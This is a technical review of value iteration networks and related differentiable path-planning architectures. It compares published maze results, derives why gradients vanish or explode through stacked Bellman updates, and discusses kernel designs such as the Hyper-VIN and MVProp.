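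The VIN's 85.9% in this table is surprising, because the same kernel size, depth and learning rate gave 96.3% in the main experiments. A similar gap appeared when Lee and colleagues reran their best settings for the public release of the code, using newer versions of Python and PyTorch. The table compares the optimality rates on 15×15 mazes with 25,000 training examples.

| | VIN, paper | VIN, rerun | GPPN, paper | GPPN, rerun |
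|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 93.9% | 83.6% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Moore | 96.3% | 85.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Differential Drive | 98.4% | 96.1% | 99.3% | 98.9% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the differences to software versions. Selection probably contributed too, because the paper reports the best result from a sweep of 25 settings. When results vary a lot between runs, the best one is likely to have been lucky, and repeating it will tend to give a lower score. This effect is larger for the VIN, whose results vary more, so the published comparison probably understates the GPPN's advantage over a typical VIN on NEWS and Moore mazes.

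The drops are even larger in the reruns on 28×28 mazes, where the VIN on Moore fell from 95.0% to 73.3%. But the released commands train for 30 epochs, while the paper used 100 for mazes of that size, so shorter training may explain much of the difference.

### Learning speed and the amount of data

The GPPN also learned in fewer epochs. The table shows how many passes through the training data each network took to first reach 90% and 95% optimality on the validation mazes.

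| | VIN, 90% | VIN, 95% | GPPN, 90% | GPPN, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 17 | never | 3 | 5 |
| Moore | 11 | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| Differential Drive | 5 | 14 | 3 | 6 |

On NEWS mazes, the GPPN needed about a sixth as many epochs as the VIN to reach 90%. But at the best NEWS settings, each GPPN update takes about 109,000 multiplications per cell, compared with 30,000 for the VIN, so the GPPN's lead in computing time is much smaller.

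Lee and colleagues found that the VIN did relatively poorly with few training mazes on two of the three movement rules. They had expected it to do relatively well, because an architecture's strong inductive bias should help most when data are scarce.

| Training mazes | VIN, NEWS | GPPN, NEWS | VIN, Moore | GPPN, Moore | VIN, Diff. Drive | GPPN, Diff. Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | 97.8% | 88.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
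| 25,000 | 93.9% | 99.2% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 97.3% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

When the number of mazes fell from 100,000 to 10,000, the gap between the VIN and the GPPN grew from 2.6 to 7.5 percentage points on NEWS mazes but shrank from 1.0 to 0.5 on Differential Drive. The trend also depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. On NEWS, the VIN failed to find a shortest path 27 times as often as the GPPN with 100,000 mazes, but only about four times as often with 10,000.

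This test also confounds the amount of data with the length of training. Every network trained for 30 epochs, so those with fewer mazes also had fewer training steps, about 9,400 with 10,000 mazes and 94,000 with 100,000. In the speed comparison, the VIN needed about 13,000 steps to reach 90% on NEWS mazes. When the number of epochs is fixed, a network that learns slowly will do badly on a small dataset even if its inductive bias helps. Training the VIN for longer on the 10,000 mazes would have separated the two effects.

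### Larger mazes and first-person images

For 28×28 mazes, Lee and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and used up to 56 updates. They also tested both planners in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The input was one first-person screenshot for each position and heading, or 900 images for a 15×15 maze. From these, a convolutional network, trained with a separate loss for map errors, predicted a map of the walls, which the planner then used. The table gives test optimality rates for both experiments, with the ViZDoom figures from Lee and colleagues.

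| | VIN, 28×28 | GPPN, 28×28 | VIN, ViZDoom | GPPN, ViZDoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 93.0% | 98.3% | 79.0% | 94.1% |
| Moore | 95.0% | 97.8% | 84.6% | 94.5% |
| Differential Drive | 93.8% | 99.0% | 96.9% | 91.4% |

The VIN's strong results on Differential Drive did not hold in the larger mazes, where it trailed the GPPN by 5.2 points. In ViZDoom, it beat the GPPN on Differential Drive by 5.5 points.

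The training results suggest that the VIN did worse on ViZDoom because it failed to fit the mazes it was trained on. On NEWS mazes, it found shortest paths from only 82.3% of training positions, even though the predicted training maps were 99.9% accurate. Lee and colleagues instead blame overfitting, because the VIN's predicted maps were much less accurate on validation mazes than on training mazes. That evidence is doubtful, because in all six rows of their results the map's validation accuracy is identical to the planner's validation success rate, which looks like a copying error.

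### Whether a planner needs to resemble value iteration

Lee and colleagues concluded that a good differentiable planner does not need the VIN's inductive biases. *LSTM Iteration Networks*, an earlier workshop version of the work, had also rejected the idea that such networks must strictly resemble path-finding algorithms.

For mazes of this size, the evidence supports a narrow version of that claim. Tamar and colleagues did not compare the VIN with a network that repeats a different local update with shared weights. The GPPN is such a network, and it usually did better than the VIN, even though it has no maximum over actions and nothing in it is trained to act as a value. The VIN's advantage over reactive networks therefore probably came from repeating the update.

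The GPPN is still far from a general-purpose network. It applies the same rule in every cell, passes information only between nearby cells, and repeats its update a fixed number of times. These assumptions suit path-finding on a grid, and the 2018 experiments did not test a network without them.

Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the difficulty of training VINs might hide a real benefit of the networks' inductive bias. Results on Differential Drive give this some support. With kernels of width 3, the VIN trained steadily and beat the GPPN by 98.4% to 96.4%. In ViZDoom, the two networks fitted the Differential Drive training mazes about equally well, with optimality rates of 99.4% and 99.5%, but the VIN did better on new mazes. The ViZDoom result calls for some caution, because both networks scored about 8 to 10 points lower on the validation mazes than on the test mazes, which is hard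 to explain if the same generator produced both sets.

Lee and colleagues examined the VIN's weights and reward maps but found no reason for its success on Differential Drive. Their code suggests that extra value maps may be the reason. The VIN has one value map on NEWS and Moore mazes but four on Differential Drive, one for each heading, and every latent action can use all four. This gives each cell a larger state and the whole network about 209,000 weights, six times as many as the best VIN on NEWS mazes. It also lets one update combine a turn with a step forward, which takes exact value iteration two updates. Consistent with this, the VIN scored 97.7% on Differential Drive with 20 updates, while exact value iteration scored 85.1%. If the extra maps are the reason, a VIN with several value maps might also train well on NEWS mazes, but Lee and colleagues did not try one.

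The same gap makes it hard to credit the gates alone for the GPPN's results. The GPPN adds gates to the VIN, but it also has a much larger state, bounded activations and more weights. Testing a recurrent network with 150 numbers per cell and no gates would have helped separate these causes. Gating is a plausible explanation, since Collins and colleagues found that gates made ordinary recurrent networks easier to train without adding capacity. Extra weights alone are a less likely explanation, because widening the VIN's kernels also added weights and made its results worse.

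Some of the VIN's errors may come from its transition kernel, which is the same in every cell and cannot represent walls directly. With 100,000 NEWS mazes and 20 updates, the VIN's optimality rate was 93.1% on the training mazes and 94.3% on the validation mazes, so it was underfitting. The kernel could cause this, but so could poor optimisation. The Hyper-VIN, a variant with map-dependent transitions, was meant to remove the kernel's limitation but was even harder to train on NEWS mazes.

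The experiments also stopped at 56 updates. Six years later, Wang and colleagues still described the difficulty of training very deep VINs as the main obstacle to long-term planning, which can require hundreds of updates.

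## Why gradients can fail when Bellman updates are stacked

Lee and colleagues suspected that gradients vanish or explode in a VIN. Anyone can check this by hand, because the planner consists only of weighted sums and maximums. The derivation shows that a training signal can vanish or explode with distance, and that there are separate problems with the maximum and with memory.

### The gradient through K updates

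Let $g^{(k)}_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the value of cell $i$ after update $k$. Backpropagation works back one update at a time:

$$g^{(k-1)}_j = \sum_i J^{(k)}_{ij}\, g^{(k)}_i, \qquad J^{(k)}_{ij} = \frac{\partial \bar V^{(k)}_i}{\partial \bar V^{(k-1)}_j} = W^V_{a^*_k(i),\, j-i}.$$

Here $a^*_k(i)$ is the action with the highest score in cell $i$ at update $k$. The weight $W^V_{a,j-i}$ multiplies the value of cell $j$ when action $a$ is scored in cell $i$, and it is zero if $j$ lies outside the kernel. The matrix $J^{(k)}$ is a Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input. Each row holds the value weights of the highest-scoring action in one cell.

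Going back through many updates multiplies their Jacobians together:

$$g^{(k)} = \big(J^{(k+1)}\big)^{\top} \cdots \big(J^{(K)}\big)^{\top} g^{(K)}.$$

Each entry of the product is a sum over all routes of $K-k$ steps between two cells, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it.

All updates use the same kernel. The gradient for one of its weights therefore adds up contributions from every update and every cell where its action won:

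$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W^V_{a,p}} = \sum_{k} \; \sum_{i:\, a^*_k(i)=a} g^{(k)}_i\, \bar V^{(k-1)}_{i+p}.$$

The last convolution is an exception, because the output layer reads its scores for all actions, including the losing ones.

### Vanishing and exploding with distance

Suppose the corridor is longer and moving right multiplies the value of the next cell by $w$. The goal's reward then reaches a cell 101 moves away after 100 multiplications. The table shows the derivative of that cell's value with respect to the reward, $w^{100}$, and with respect to the shared weight, $100\,w^{99}$. Both derivatives count only the first arrival at the goal.

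| Weight $w$ | Effect of the reward | Effect of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 37 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | 268 |
| 1.1 | 13,800 | 1,250,000 |

The effect of the reward stays between a tenth and ten times its original size only if $w$ is between about 0.977 and 1.023. The gradient cap of 40 that Lee and colleagues used would shrink a gradient of 1.25 million by a factor of about 31,000. If the cap rescales the whole gradient, as is usual, the contributions of all other examples in the batch shrink by the same factor, and one distant cell can determine the direction of the step.

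Capping gradients also doesn't limit the values, which grow through the same Jacobians in the forward pass. This might explain why the widest VINs diverged despite the cap. The growth factor per update is at most the sum of the absolute values of the winning action's weights on the value map, and a kernel of width 11 has 121 such weights per map. If each weight were 0.02, the sum would be 2.42, compared with only 0.18 for the nine weights of a width-3 kernel.

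Kernels whose weights add up to 1 can still lose the signal. Suppose an untrained planner in the corridor gives each of three neighbouring cells a weight of one third. Only one 100-step route reaches a cell 100 steps away, and it contributes $(1/3)^{100}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-48}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. A long-range planner therefore needs kernels that are sharp as well as correctly scaled.

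These results follow from the formulas, but the experimental evidence that they explain the failures of real VINs is indirect. In *Value Iteration Networks with Double Estimator for Planetary Rover Path Planning*, Jin, Lan and colleagues (2021) tried adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, and normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network. Both are standard remedies for deep networks, but neither made the VIN more stable or more accurate.

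A second finding from the same experiments fits the gradient explanation better. A VIN trained from scratch on 64×64 maps did much worse than one trained first on 28×28 maps and then briefly on the larger ones. Better weights therefore existed for the same architecture, but direct training did not find them. Long routes are the most likely reason, although Jin and colleagues did not test this separately.

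### Discounting helps convergence but weakens distant signals

If the value weights of each action are non-negative and add up to $\gamma$, every row of the Jacobian also adds up to $\gamma$. The shrinking that makes value iteration converge therefore also shrinks the gradient with respect to the starting values, so the output of a convergent planner necessarily depends less on those values with each update.

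Forgetting the starting values does no harm, since they are all zero. The network adds the reward map again at every update, so the goal's signal fades with distance from the goal and not with the total number of updates. This fading is still a problem, because distance makes planning hard. Once the values in the corridor have settled, the scores for moving right and left in a cell $d$ moves from the goal differ by $w^{d-1}$, except at the far end. With $w = 0.9$, the output layer would need to multiply the scores by 4.6 to give the correct move a probability of 99% next to the goal, and by about 173,000 to do the same 101 moves away.

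With $w = 0.99$, a multiplier of 13 is enough at that distance, but the values converge more slowly. Shrinking the largest error to 1% of its initial size takes up to 459 updates, compared with 44 for $w = 0.9$.

Without discounting, the values in the VIN's corridor never settle, because the agent can keep returning to the goal. The policy is still correct, because the scores for right and left differ by exactly 1 at every distance the updates have reached. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) give a more general reason to think value iteration can work without discounting. In *Revisiting Value Iteration*, they prove that it converges geometrically, meaning by a constant factor per update, even when the aim is to maximise average reward. Their proof assumes a single optimal policy that eventually leads to the same group of states from every start.

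This result applies to value iteration on a known problem. A VIN still has to learn weights very close to 1, and nothing in its design keeps them there. QMDP-Net's softmax over its transition weights prevents explosions, but it doesn't guarantee sharp kernels.

### The maximum and the losing actions

The maximum over actions has a slope of 1 for the winning action and 0 for all others. A gradient that passes through it therefore keeps its size, whereas a squashing function such as tanh usually shrinks it. The zero slope is correct for small changes, since a slightly better losing action would still lose. But an action that loses because its weights are badly wrong gets no correction from that cell until the output layer uses its score.

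In the five-cell corridor, suppose training starts with a value weight of −0.1 for moving right, instead of 0.9, and all the other weights are correct. Cell 4 gets a value of 1 from the reward. In cell 3, moving right scores −0.1 and moving left scores 0. The update takes the higher score, so cell 3's value stays at 0 and information about the goal doesn't spread past cell 4.

A training example in cell 1 or 2 cannot fix this. The next cell to the right has a value of zero, so the faulty weight does not affect the score in cell 1 or 2. No gradient reaches the weight through cell 3 either, because the max there discards the score that depends on it. An example in cell 3 helps because the output layer receives the discarded score directly, so training raises the weight. Every cell uses the same kernel, so the correction helps along the whole corridor.

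Examples close to the goal are therefore valuable, and both Tamar and colleagues and Lee and colleagues included them in their training sets. The large number of latent actions also makes it more likely that at least one carries values in any given needed direction.

Replacing the maximum with a softmax-weighted average of the scores gives the losing actions a gradient. Jin and colleagues tested a VIN with this change on 28×28 maps with 42 updates. With their standard learning-rate schedule, the success rate rose only from 89.3% to 89.7%. With a schedule that raises the learning rate and then lowers it, the success rate rose from 92.0% to 94.5%. At this depth, the lack of gradients for losing actions was apparently not the main problem.

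The maximum could also contribute to the swings between epochs, though this is a conjecture. When a small change in the weights changes which action has the highest value, a row of the Jacobian changes abruptly. Because the weights are shared, this can happen in many cells and updates at once.

### Overestimation

The maximum of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the other, so its average is 0.5. If every update adds the same error and the discount factor is 0.9, the total error approaches 5.

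Reinforcement learning researchers knew this problem from Q-learning, which learns action values from experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) addresses it by choosing the action with one set of weights and estimating its value with another. If one set overestimates an action's value by chance, the other is unlikely to overestimate it as much.

Jin and colleagues applied this idea to the VIN, with two sets of kernels, A and B:

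$$\bar V_A = \bar Q_A\big(\arg\max_a \bar Q_B\big), \qquad \bar V_B = \bar Q_B\big(\arg\max_a \bar Q_A\big).$$

The network averages the two results with learned weights and passes the average to the next update. The comparison also included a convolutional network with two branches and no planner. All the networks learned from routes that a standard search algorithm had found on 10,000 maps of 28×28 cells, half of them obstacles. The table gives success rates on new maps, including larger ones.

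| | 28×28 | 64×64, no further training | 128×128, no further training | 128×128, after training on 100 such maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 92.0% | 70.0% | 35.1% | 49.0% |
| Softmax VIN | 94.5% | 74.5% | 37.0% | 53.6% |
| Double-estimator VIN | 99.9% | 87.7% | 60.9% | 88.7% |
| Convolutional network | 98.6% | 37.0% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

The double estimator clearly improved the VIN, but it is less clear that it did so by reducing overestimation. As in the corridor, values that are all overestimated by a similar factor can still give an optimal policy. Jin and colleagues concede a similar point about uniform errors and argue that the errors are uneven in practice, but they did not measure the values.

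Besides separating choice from evaluation, the change doubled the number of kernels and averaged two estimates, which often improves a network by itself. It also changed the gradients, because an action that doesn't have the highest value in A still receives a gradient in A if B selects it. A VIN with two sets of kernels and an ordinary maximum in each would have been a useful control.

The case for an upward bias at the start of training is stronger. With random weights, the scores of the latent actions in a cell are effectively random draws. On average, the highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 600 is about three standard deviations above it. An untrained VIN with many latent actions therefore tends to produce positive values, which feed into the next update.

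### Memory

Computing the weight gradient requires the value map and each cell's winning action from every update. For a 100×100 maze with 1,800 updates, that means storing at least 36 million numbers, or 144 megabytes at four bytes each. A GPPN with 300 numbers per cell at each update would need at least 22 gigabytes for one maze, unless it recomputed some of them during the backward pass. Gates may therefore make deep planners easier to train but also increase the graphics card memory they need.

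Jin and colleagues ran into this memory limit and had to reduce their batches from 128 or 256 examples on the small maps to 32 on the larger ones. Limited memory restricts depth and batch size but doesn't make the gradient less accurate. Implicit differentiation avoids storing each step.

### A planner that provably trains

For a simplified planner, training is guaranteed to succeed. Gehring, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding End-to-End Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods as Implicit Parameterization*, studied two ways of fitting a value function to data. Both predict the value of a state as a weighted sum $\phi(s)^\top\theta$ of fixed features $\phi(s)$, and both minimise the squared error. The explicit method learns the weights $\theta$ directly. The implicit method learns a small latent MDP with only one action, and its values serve as the weights:

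$$\theta = u + \eta P \theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = (I - \eta P)^{-1} u.$$

The vector $u$ holds the learned rewards, $P$ holds the learned transition probabilities, and $\eta < 1$ is an internal discount factor. A softmax makes each row of $P$ a valid probability distribution. The two methods can represent the same functions, so any difference between them comes from training.

The implicit loss isn't convex in $u$ and $P$ together, which means that gradient descent could in principle get stuck. Gehring and colleagues proved that it does not. When training steps are infinitely small, the weights follow

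$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -M\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $M$ is a matrix that changes during training but always has eigenvalues above some fixed positive number. The explicit method follows the same equation without $M$. The matrix can bend the path and change the speed, but the loss keeps falling until $\nabla L(\theta)$ is zero. Since the loss is convex in $\theta$, that point is a global minimum.

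The free reward vector $u$ makes this result less surprising. For any transitions $P$, setting $u = (I - \eta P)\theta^*$ produces any desired weights $\theta^*$, and fitting $u$ is ordinary linear regression even with $P$ frozen. The long products of Jacobians remain in the expansion $(I-\eta P)^{-1} = I + \eta P + \eta^2P^2 + \cdots$, and its later terms still fade. But the first term, $I$, gives every weight a direct link to its own reward that does not fade.

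The implicit method is fastest when all values are too high or too low by a similar amount. With $\eta = 0.95$, raising every reward by 0.05 raises every value by 1, which is 20 times as much. This factor applies once when the gradient passes back to the rewards and again when the new rewards change the values, so this kind of error can shrink about 400 times as fast at the same learning rate.

The implicit method's gradients can also be less noisy than the explicit method's. With a separate weight for each of 1,000 data points and batches of 25, the average squared size of an explicit update is 40 times the squared size of the average update. For the implicit method, this ratio is close to 1 if all the errors are equal and $\eta$ is close to 1, but measurements of it in the experiments were inconclusive.

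Gehring and colleagues tested the speed prediction on three small problems: a chain of states, a grid with four rooms, and a car that must build momentum to climb a hill. They added a constant between 0 and 1 to all rewards, which shifts all the values together. After 300 training steps, the explicit method's error rose steeply with the size of the constant, while the implicit method's rose much less. Each result covered 20 random seeds, and runs with four latent actions showed the same pattern. However, the implicit method needed learning rates 32 to 64 times smaller, which means much of the theoretical speed-up cannot carry over to practice.

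The theorem leaves out most of what makes a VIN hard to train. It covers only one action, so it has no maximum. Gehring and colleagues note that with several actions the planner has the same Jacobian as a one-action chain that follows the optimal policy, but they do not prove convergence for that case. The planner also solves for its values exactly instead of stopping after $K$ updates, and its softmax and discount factor prevent exploding gradients. Each weight has its own reward, whereas a VIN computes its reward map from the input with a small shared network.

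The speed advantage may not help with imitation learning either. Implicit training is fastest at correcting an error that shifts every value by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't change the softmax probabilities, and so doesn't affect the agent's moves, if the value weights add up to the same total for every action and the output layer passes the action scores on unchanged.

### Training losses that favour a wrong model

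A global minimum of the loss is useful only if it corresponds to a good model. MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, popularised a loss that compares the real rewards from a recorded game with the rewards the model predicts when run forward on the same actions. Like a VIN's loss, it does not check the model's internal states. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives two cases where a simplified version of this loss goes wrong.

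In the first example, the agent moves to state A or state C with equal probability. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right gives 0 in A and 1 in C. An agent that sees which state it is in can always earn 1. Sampling from the true model without seeing the real outcome gives A or C at random, so the predicted reward is wrong half the time and the average squared error is 1/2. A wrong model that always predicts a third state B, where both actions give a reward of 1/2, has an error of only 1/4. The wrong model therefore has the lower loss even with unlimited data, and under it the best policy has a value of 1/2 instead of 1.

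The second case is deterministic. In the real environment, the agent makes $H$ moves, and only the last one affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The wrong model predicts the correct reward for every sequence except always going right, for which it predicts 100. Random moves produce that sequence with probability $(1/2)^H$, or about one in a billion for 30 moves. A planner that relied on the model would always go right and receive no reward. Jiang shows that learning to predict the next state avoids this problem with far less data.

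Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, extend the criticism to a family of losses that evaluate a model by its value predictions. They prove that these losses, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function, and they propose corrections. They also find that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values accurately, although calibrated stochastic models still have an advantage.

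Training a model to predict its own next state can also fail to improve planning. In experiments from *VPFlow* (2026), a planner that learns to reach goals from recorded data, lower error in predicting the next internal state went with worse planning. On one task with camera images, that error fell almost to zero and the agent never reached the goal, because the network had learned an internal state that was trivial to predict. Training on values prevented this collapse, but the design also lacked the usual safeguards against it. Jiang describes the same incentive, which arises because the network learns the internal states that it is trained to predict.

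The first of Jiang's cases does not apply directly to the standard VIN experiments, because their mazes are deterministic. The second is more relevant, since a latent MDP can fit all the training data and still be wrong about routes outside it. Jiang stresses that the counterexamples hold only without further assumptions, and that the loss may be sound in more structured problems.

### Simple rules with complicated values

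Learning the values or the policy directly would be easier than training through stacked Bellman updates, but *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) shows that it can require an enormous network even when the environment's rules are simple.

In their example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Every move deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest to the left, and the agent earns a reward of about 1 whenever the first digit is 1. One of its two actions also changes a digit $H$ places down, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. This affects the reward about $H$ moves later. Although the rule that gives the next state for each action consists of at most three straight lines, the best action depends on digit $H+1$, which alternates between 0 and 1 across the interval and divides it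 into $2^{H+1}$ pieces, or 2,048 for $H = 10$.

Dong and colleagues prove that for a piecewise linear policy to earn at least 92% of the optimal reward, its number of pieces must grow exponentially with $H$, so a network of fixed depth would have to be exponentially wide. Planning $k$ steps ahead with the correct rules divides the number of pieces the value function needs by about $2^k$.

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap for logic circuits. In one of their examples, the state is a string of bits, each action flips two of them, and only the all-zero string gives a reward. A small circuit of fixed depth can compute the effect of any action. To tell whether the reward is reachable, a circuit must determine whether the number of ones is even, which requires exponential size at fixed depth.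 The same kind of gap exists for a much broader class of problems.

Such problems also arise in randomly generated environments. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 environments whose rules had at most four pieces, and 8.6% of them had an optimal policy with more than 100 pieces. When the generator favoured fluctuating rules, 68.7% of environments had an optimal policy with more than 1,000 pieces. In one environment with a 765-piece optimal policy, a standard Q-learning method did not get close to the optimum even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million runs. Planning only three steps ahead with a learned model brought the reward near the optimum.

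Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to limited expressivity, but their own formula casts some doubt on this. A two-layer network with 16,384 neurons can have 16,385 pieces, more than enough for a 765-piece policy but too few for the exact value function, which had about 40,000. Training may therefore have been part of the problem. They also found no realistic robot-control task where a sufficiently large ordinary network could not match the best known performance.

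Stacking Bellman updates inside a network could in principle supply the missing linear pieces. In the binary example, each move doubles the difference between two nearby states, which is how a few straight lines turn into thousands of pieces. After ten moves, a small change in the first state has grown 1,024-fold, so the same doubling that makes the network expressive can also make its gradients explode. Dong and colleagues tried a design similar to the VIN on one of their one-dimensional environments and found it hard to optimise even there. They left open which other non-linear function classes could be both highly expressive and efficient to train.

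## What a fixed transition kernel cannot represent

A VIN for grid maps applies one set of kernel weights in every cell of every map. In its latent MDP, moving right has the same effect whether the next cell is open floor or a wall. In a real maze, the agent moves if the next cell is open and stays put or crashes if it is a wall. Lee and colleagues conclude that a VIN cannot solve a maze the way value iteration does with the correct model, because the correct transitions differ from cell to cell and from maze to maze.

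Ishida describes two related differences between value iteration and a VIN. Value iteration takes the maximum only over the moves possible in a state, whereas a VIN takes it over all latent actions in every state. The VIN also assigns rewards to cells rather than moves, so it cannot penalise one particular step. With a single reward map, it therefore has no good way to represent a thin wall between two open cells, since a penalty on either cell also discourages entering it from its open sides.

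### Walls as penalties

A VIN compensates for its fixed transitions by assigning strongly negative rewards to obstacles. Tamar and colleagues plotted these rewards, and Lee and colleagues found the same workaround in a VIN trained on mazes.

On maps of limited size, this can work perfectly. If the penalty for entering a wall is larger than anything the agent could gain from a shortcut through it, the best plan in the latent MDP never enters a wall and is also the best plan in the real maze.

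The penalty needed to keep the agent out of a wall depends on the length of the detour. Suppose the goal is directly behind a wall cell, entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Counting only the first arrival, going through the wall scores $0.9 - c$ for a penalty of $c$, and walking around it in $L$ moves scores $0.9^{L-1}$. With a penalty of 0.6, going through the wall scores 0.30, a 12-move detour 0.31 and a 13-move detour 0.28. A network with this penalty makes no mistakes on maps where such detours take at most 12 moves, so training on those maps doesn't correct it, and the network sends the agent into the wall on larger maps with longer detours.

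In this example, a penalty of 0.9 would be enough for a detour of any length. But if every move has a cost and there is no discounting, no fixed penalty is enough for all maps. *Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2018) identifies this as one of the main reasons planners trained on small maps fail on larger ones.

In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, Ishida and Henriques (2022) measured how well a VIN learns to avoid walls. They trained one on 4,000 mazes and checked whether every valid move from a cell scored higher than every move into a wall. The check failed in 24.6% of cells. They call that an unacceptably high chance of collision, but a cell can fail this check without causing a collision. The agent takes only the highest-scoring move, which can be valid even if another valid move scores lower than a move into a wall. Ishida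 and Henriques also found false peaks in the value map, where the agent got stuck.

### Hyper-VIN: a separate kernel for every cell

The direct remedy is to let the kernel vary. Lee and colleagues built the Hyper-VIN, in which a second network reads the maze and predicts a separate kernel for each cell:

$$\bar V^{(k)}(i,j) = \max_a \sum_{p,q} \Big( W^{R,(i,j)}_{a,p,q}\, \bar R(i+p,\, j+q) + W^{V,(i,j)}_{a,p,q}\, \bar V^{(k-1)}(i+p,\, j+q) \Big).$$

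This update differs from the VIN's only in the superscript $(i,j)$ on the weights, which lets the network represent exact value iteration. The kernel puts a weight of $\gamma$ on the neighbour if the move is free and on the cell itself if the move is blocked. The second network only has to detect which neighbours are walls.

Lee and colleagues included the Hyper-VIN in their seven-run comparison, which used 20 updates and half the usual hidden size. The table shows its results alongside the earlier ones for the VIN and the GPPN.

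| | NEWS, average optimality | NEWS, standard deviation | Diff. Drive, average optimality | Diff. Drive, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-VIN | 75.1% | 11.4 | 77.6% | 1.9 |
| VIN | 85.8% | 6.6 | 97.8% | 0.1 |
| GPPN | 98.9% | 0.2 | 98.1% | 0.9 |
| Exact value iteration, 20 updates | 94.2% | – | 85.1% | – |

This is the clearest evidence that a planner can be expressive and still hard to train. When training goes badly, researchers usually don't know how well the best weights would have done. Here, exact value iteration shows that the Hyper-VIN has weights that score at least 94.2% on NEWS mazes, and training fell short by 19 points on average. With seven runs, that shortfall is more than four standard errors. The 10.7-point gap between the Hyper-VIN and the VIN is only about two standard errors, so it is less certain that the extra freedom made the results worse. The scores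 come from test mazes, so overfitting may also have contributed, but the wide spread between seeds suggests that optimisation was a large part of the problem.

On Differential Drive, the Hyper-VIN reached the goal from 94.8% of states, compared with 85.1% for exact value iteration. Value iteration found a shortest path whenever it found a path, but the Hyper-VIN often took a longer route, so it had evidently learned something other than value iteration.

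The GPPN's kernels were 11 cells wide and the Hyper-VIN's were 3, but this difference explains little of the GPPN's lead. In the main experiments, a GPPN with 3-cell kernels and the full hidden size scored 97.4% on NEWS mazes after 20 updates. It could beat exact value iteration because even a 3-cell kernel covers the diagonal neighbours, which are two NEWS moves away, so information can travel up to twice as far in the same number of updates.

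Lee and colleagues did not establish why the Hyper-VIN trained so badly, but the number of weights it predicts is a plausible reason. A VIN with 300 latent actions and one reward map has 5,400 kernel weights, while a Hyper-VIN of the same size predicts about 1.2 million for every 15×15 maze. The predicted weights are not constrained to be probabilities, and any errors in them pass through 20 updates. The predicted kernels also took up so much GPU memory that Lee and colleagues had to halve the hidden size of all the networks in the comparison.

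Transitions that vary by location are much easier to learn in a more restricted form. *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* (Nie, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses a small classifier that reads the 3×3 patch around a cell and predicts the probability of each next position. The reward map is fixed, with +10 at the goal and −0.5 elsewhere. The table compares optimality rates on new mazes.

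| Maze size | VIN | GPPN | Capability Iteration Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15 | 89.1% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| 28×28 | 80.9% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| 45×45 | 63.3% | 92.3% | 99.0% |

For these results, Nie and colleagues trained the classifier separately, on examples of where the agent landed after each move. This task is easy because a 3×3 patch of open and blocked cells has only 512 possible patterns, and it requires no gradients through the planner. In a separate experiment on 15×15 mazes, they trained the whole network end to end with at least five seeds, and it still learned faster and more steadily than the VIN and the GPPN. The Hyper-VIN's failure therefore does not rule out training place-dependent transitions through a planner. Wang and colleagues later used a "dynamic" kernel of this kind in their 5,000-layer planner.

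### VProp and MVProp: a propagation factor for every cell

Nardelli and colleagues looked for the smallest set of place-dependent numbers that would be enough for a grid. Their first planner, VProp, has no kernel weights at all. A convolutional network reads the map and gives each cell a reward $r^{\text{in}}$ for entering, a cost $r^{\text{out}}$ for leaving and a propagation factor $p$, all between 0 and 1. The values start at zero, and the update is

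$$v^{(k)}_{i} = \max\Big( v^{(k-1)}_{i},\; \max_{j \in N(i)} \big( p_{i}\, v^{(k-1)}_{j} + r^{\text{in}}_{j} - r^{\text{out}}_{i} \big) \Big),$$

where $N(i)$ contains the cells next to cell $i$. Moving to each neighbour is a separate action, and the agent goes to the neighbour with the highest final value. The factor $p$ works like a discount factor that varies from cell to cell. A value near 1 lets information through, and a value near 0 blocks it.

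The penalty for leaving the goal can also stop an agent from collecting the goal's reward repeatedly, which inflated the values in the earlier corridor example. If the penalty equals the reward for entering, the agent gains nothing by leaving and coming back.

VProp can still represent a wall in two ways, with a low propagation factor or with a penalty. Training on small maps may settle on the penalty, which then fails on larger maps. The second planner, MVProp, removes that option. It has one reward $r$ per cell, between 0 and 1, which is also the cell's starting value:

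$$v^{(k)}_{i} = \max\Big( v^{(k-1)}_{i},\; \max_{j \in N(i)} \big( r_{i} + p_{i}\,( v^{(k-1)}_{j} - r_{i}) \big) \Big).$$

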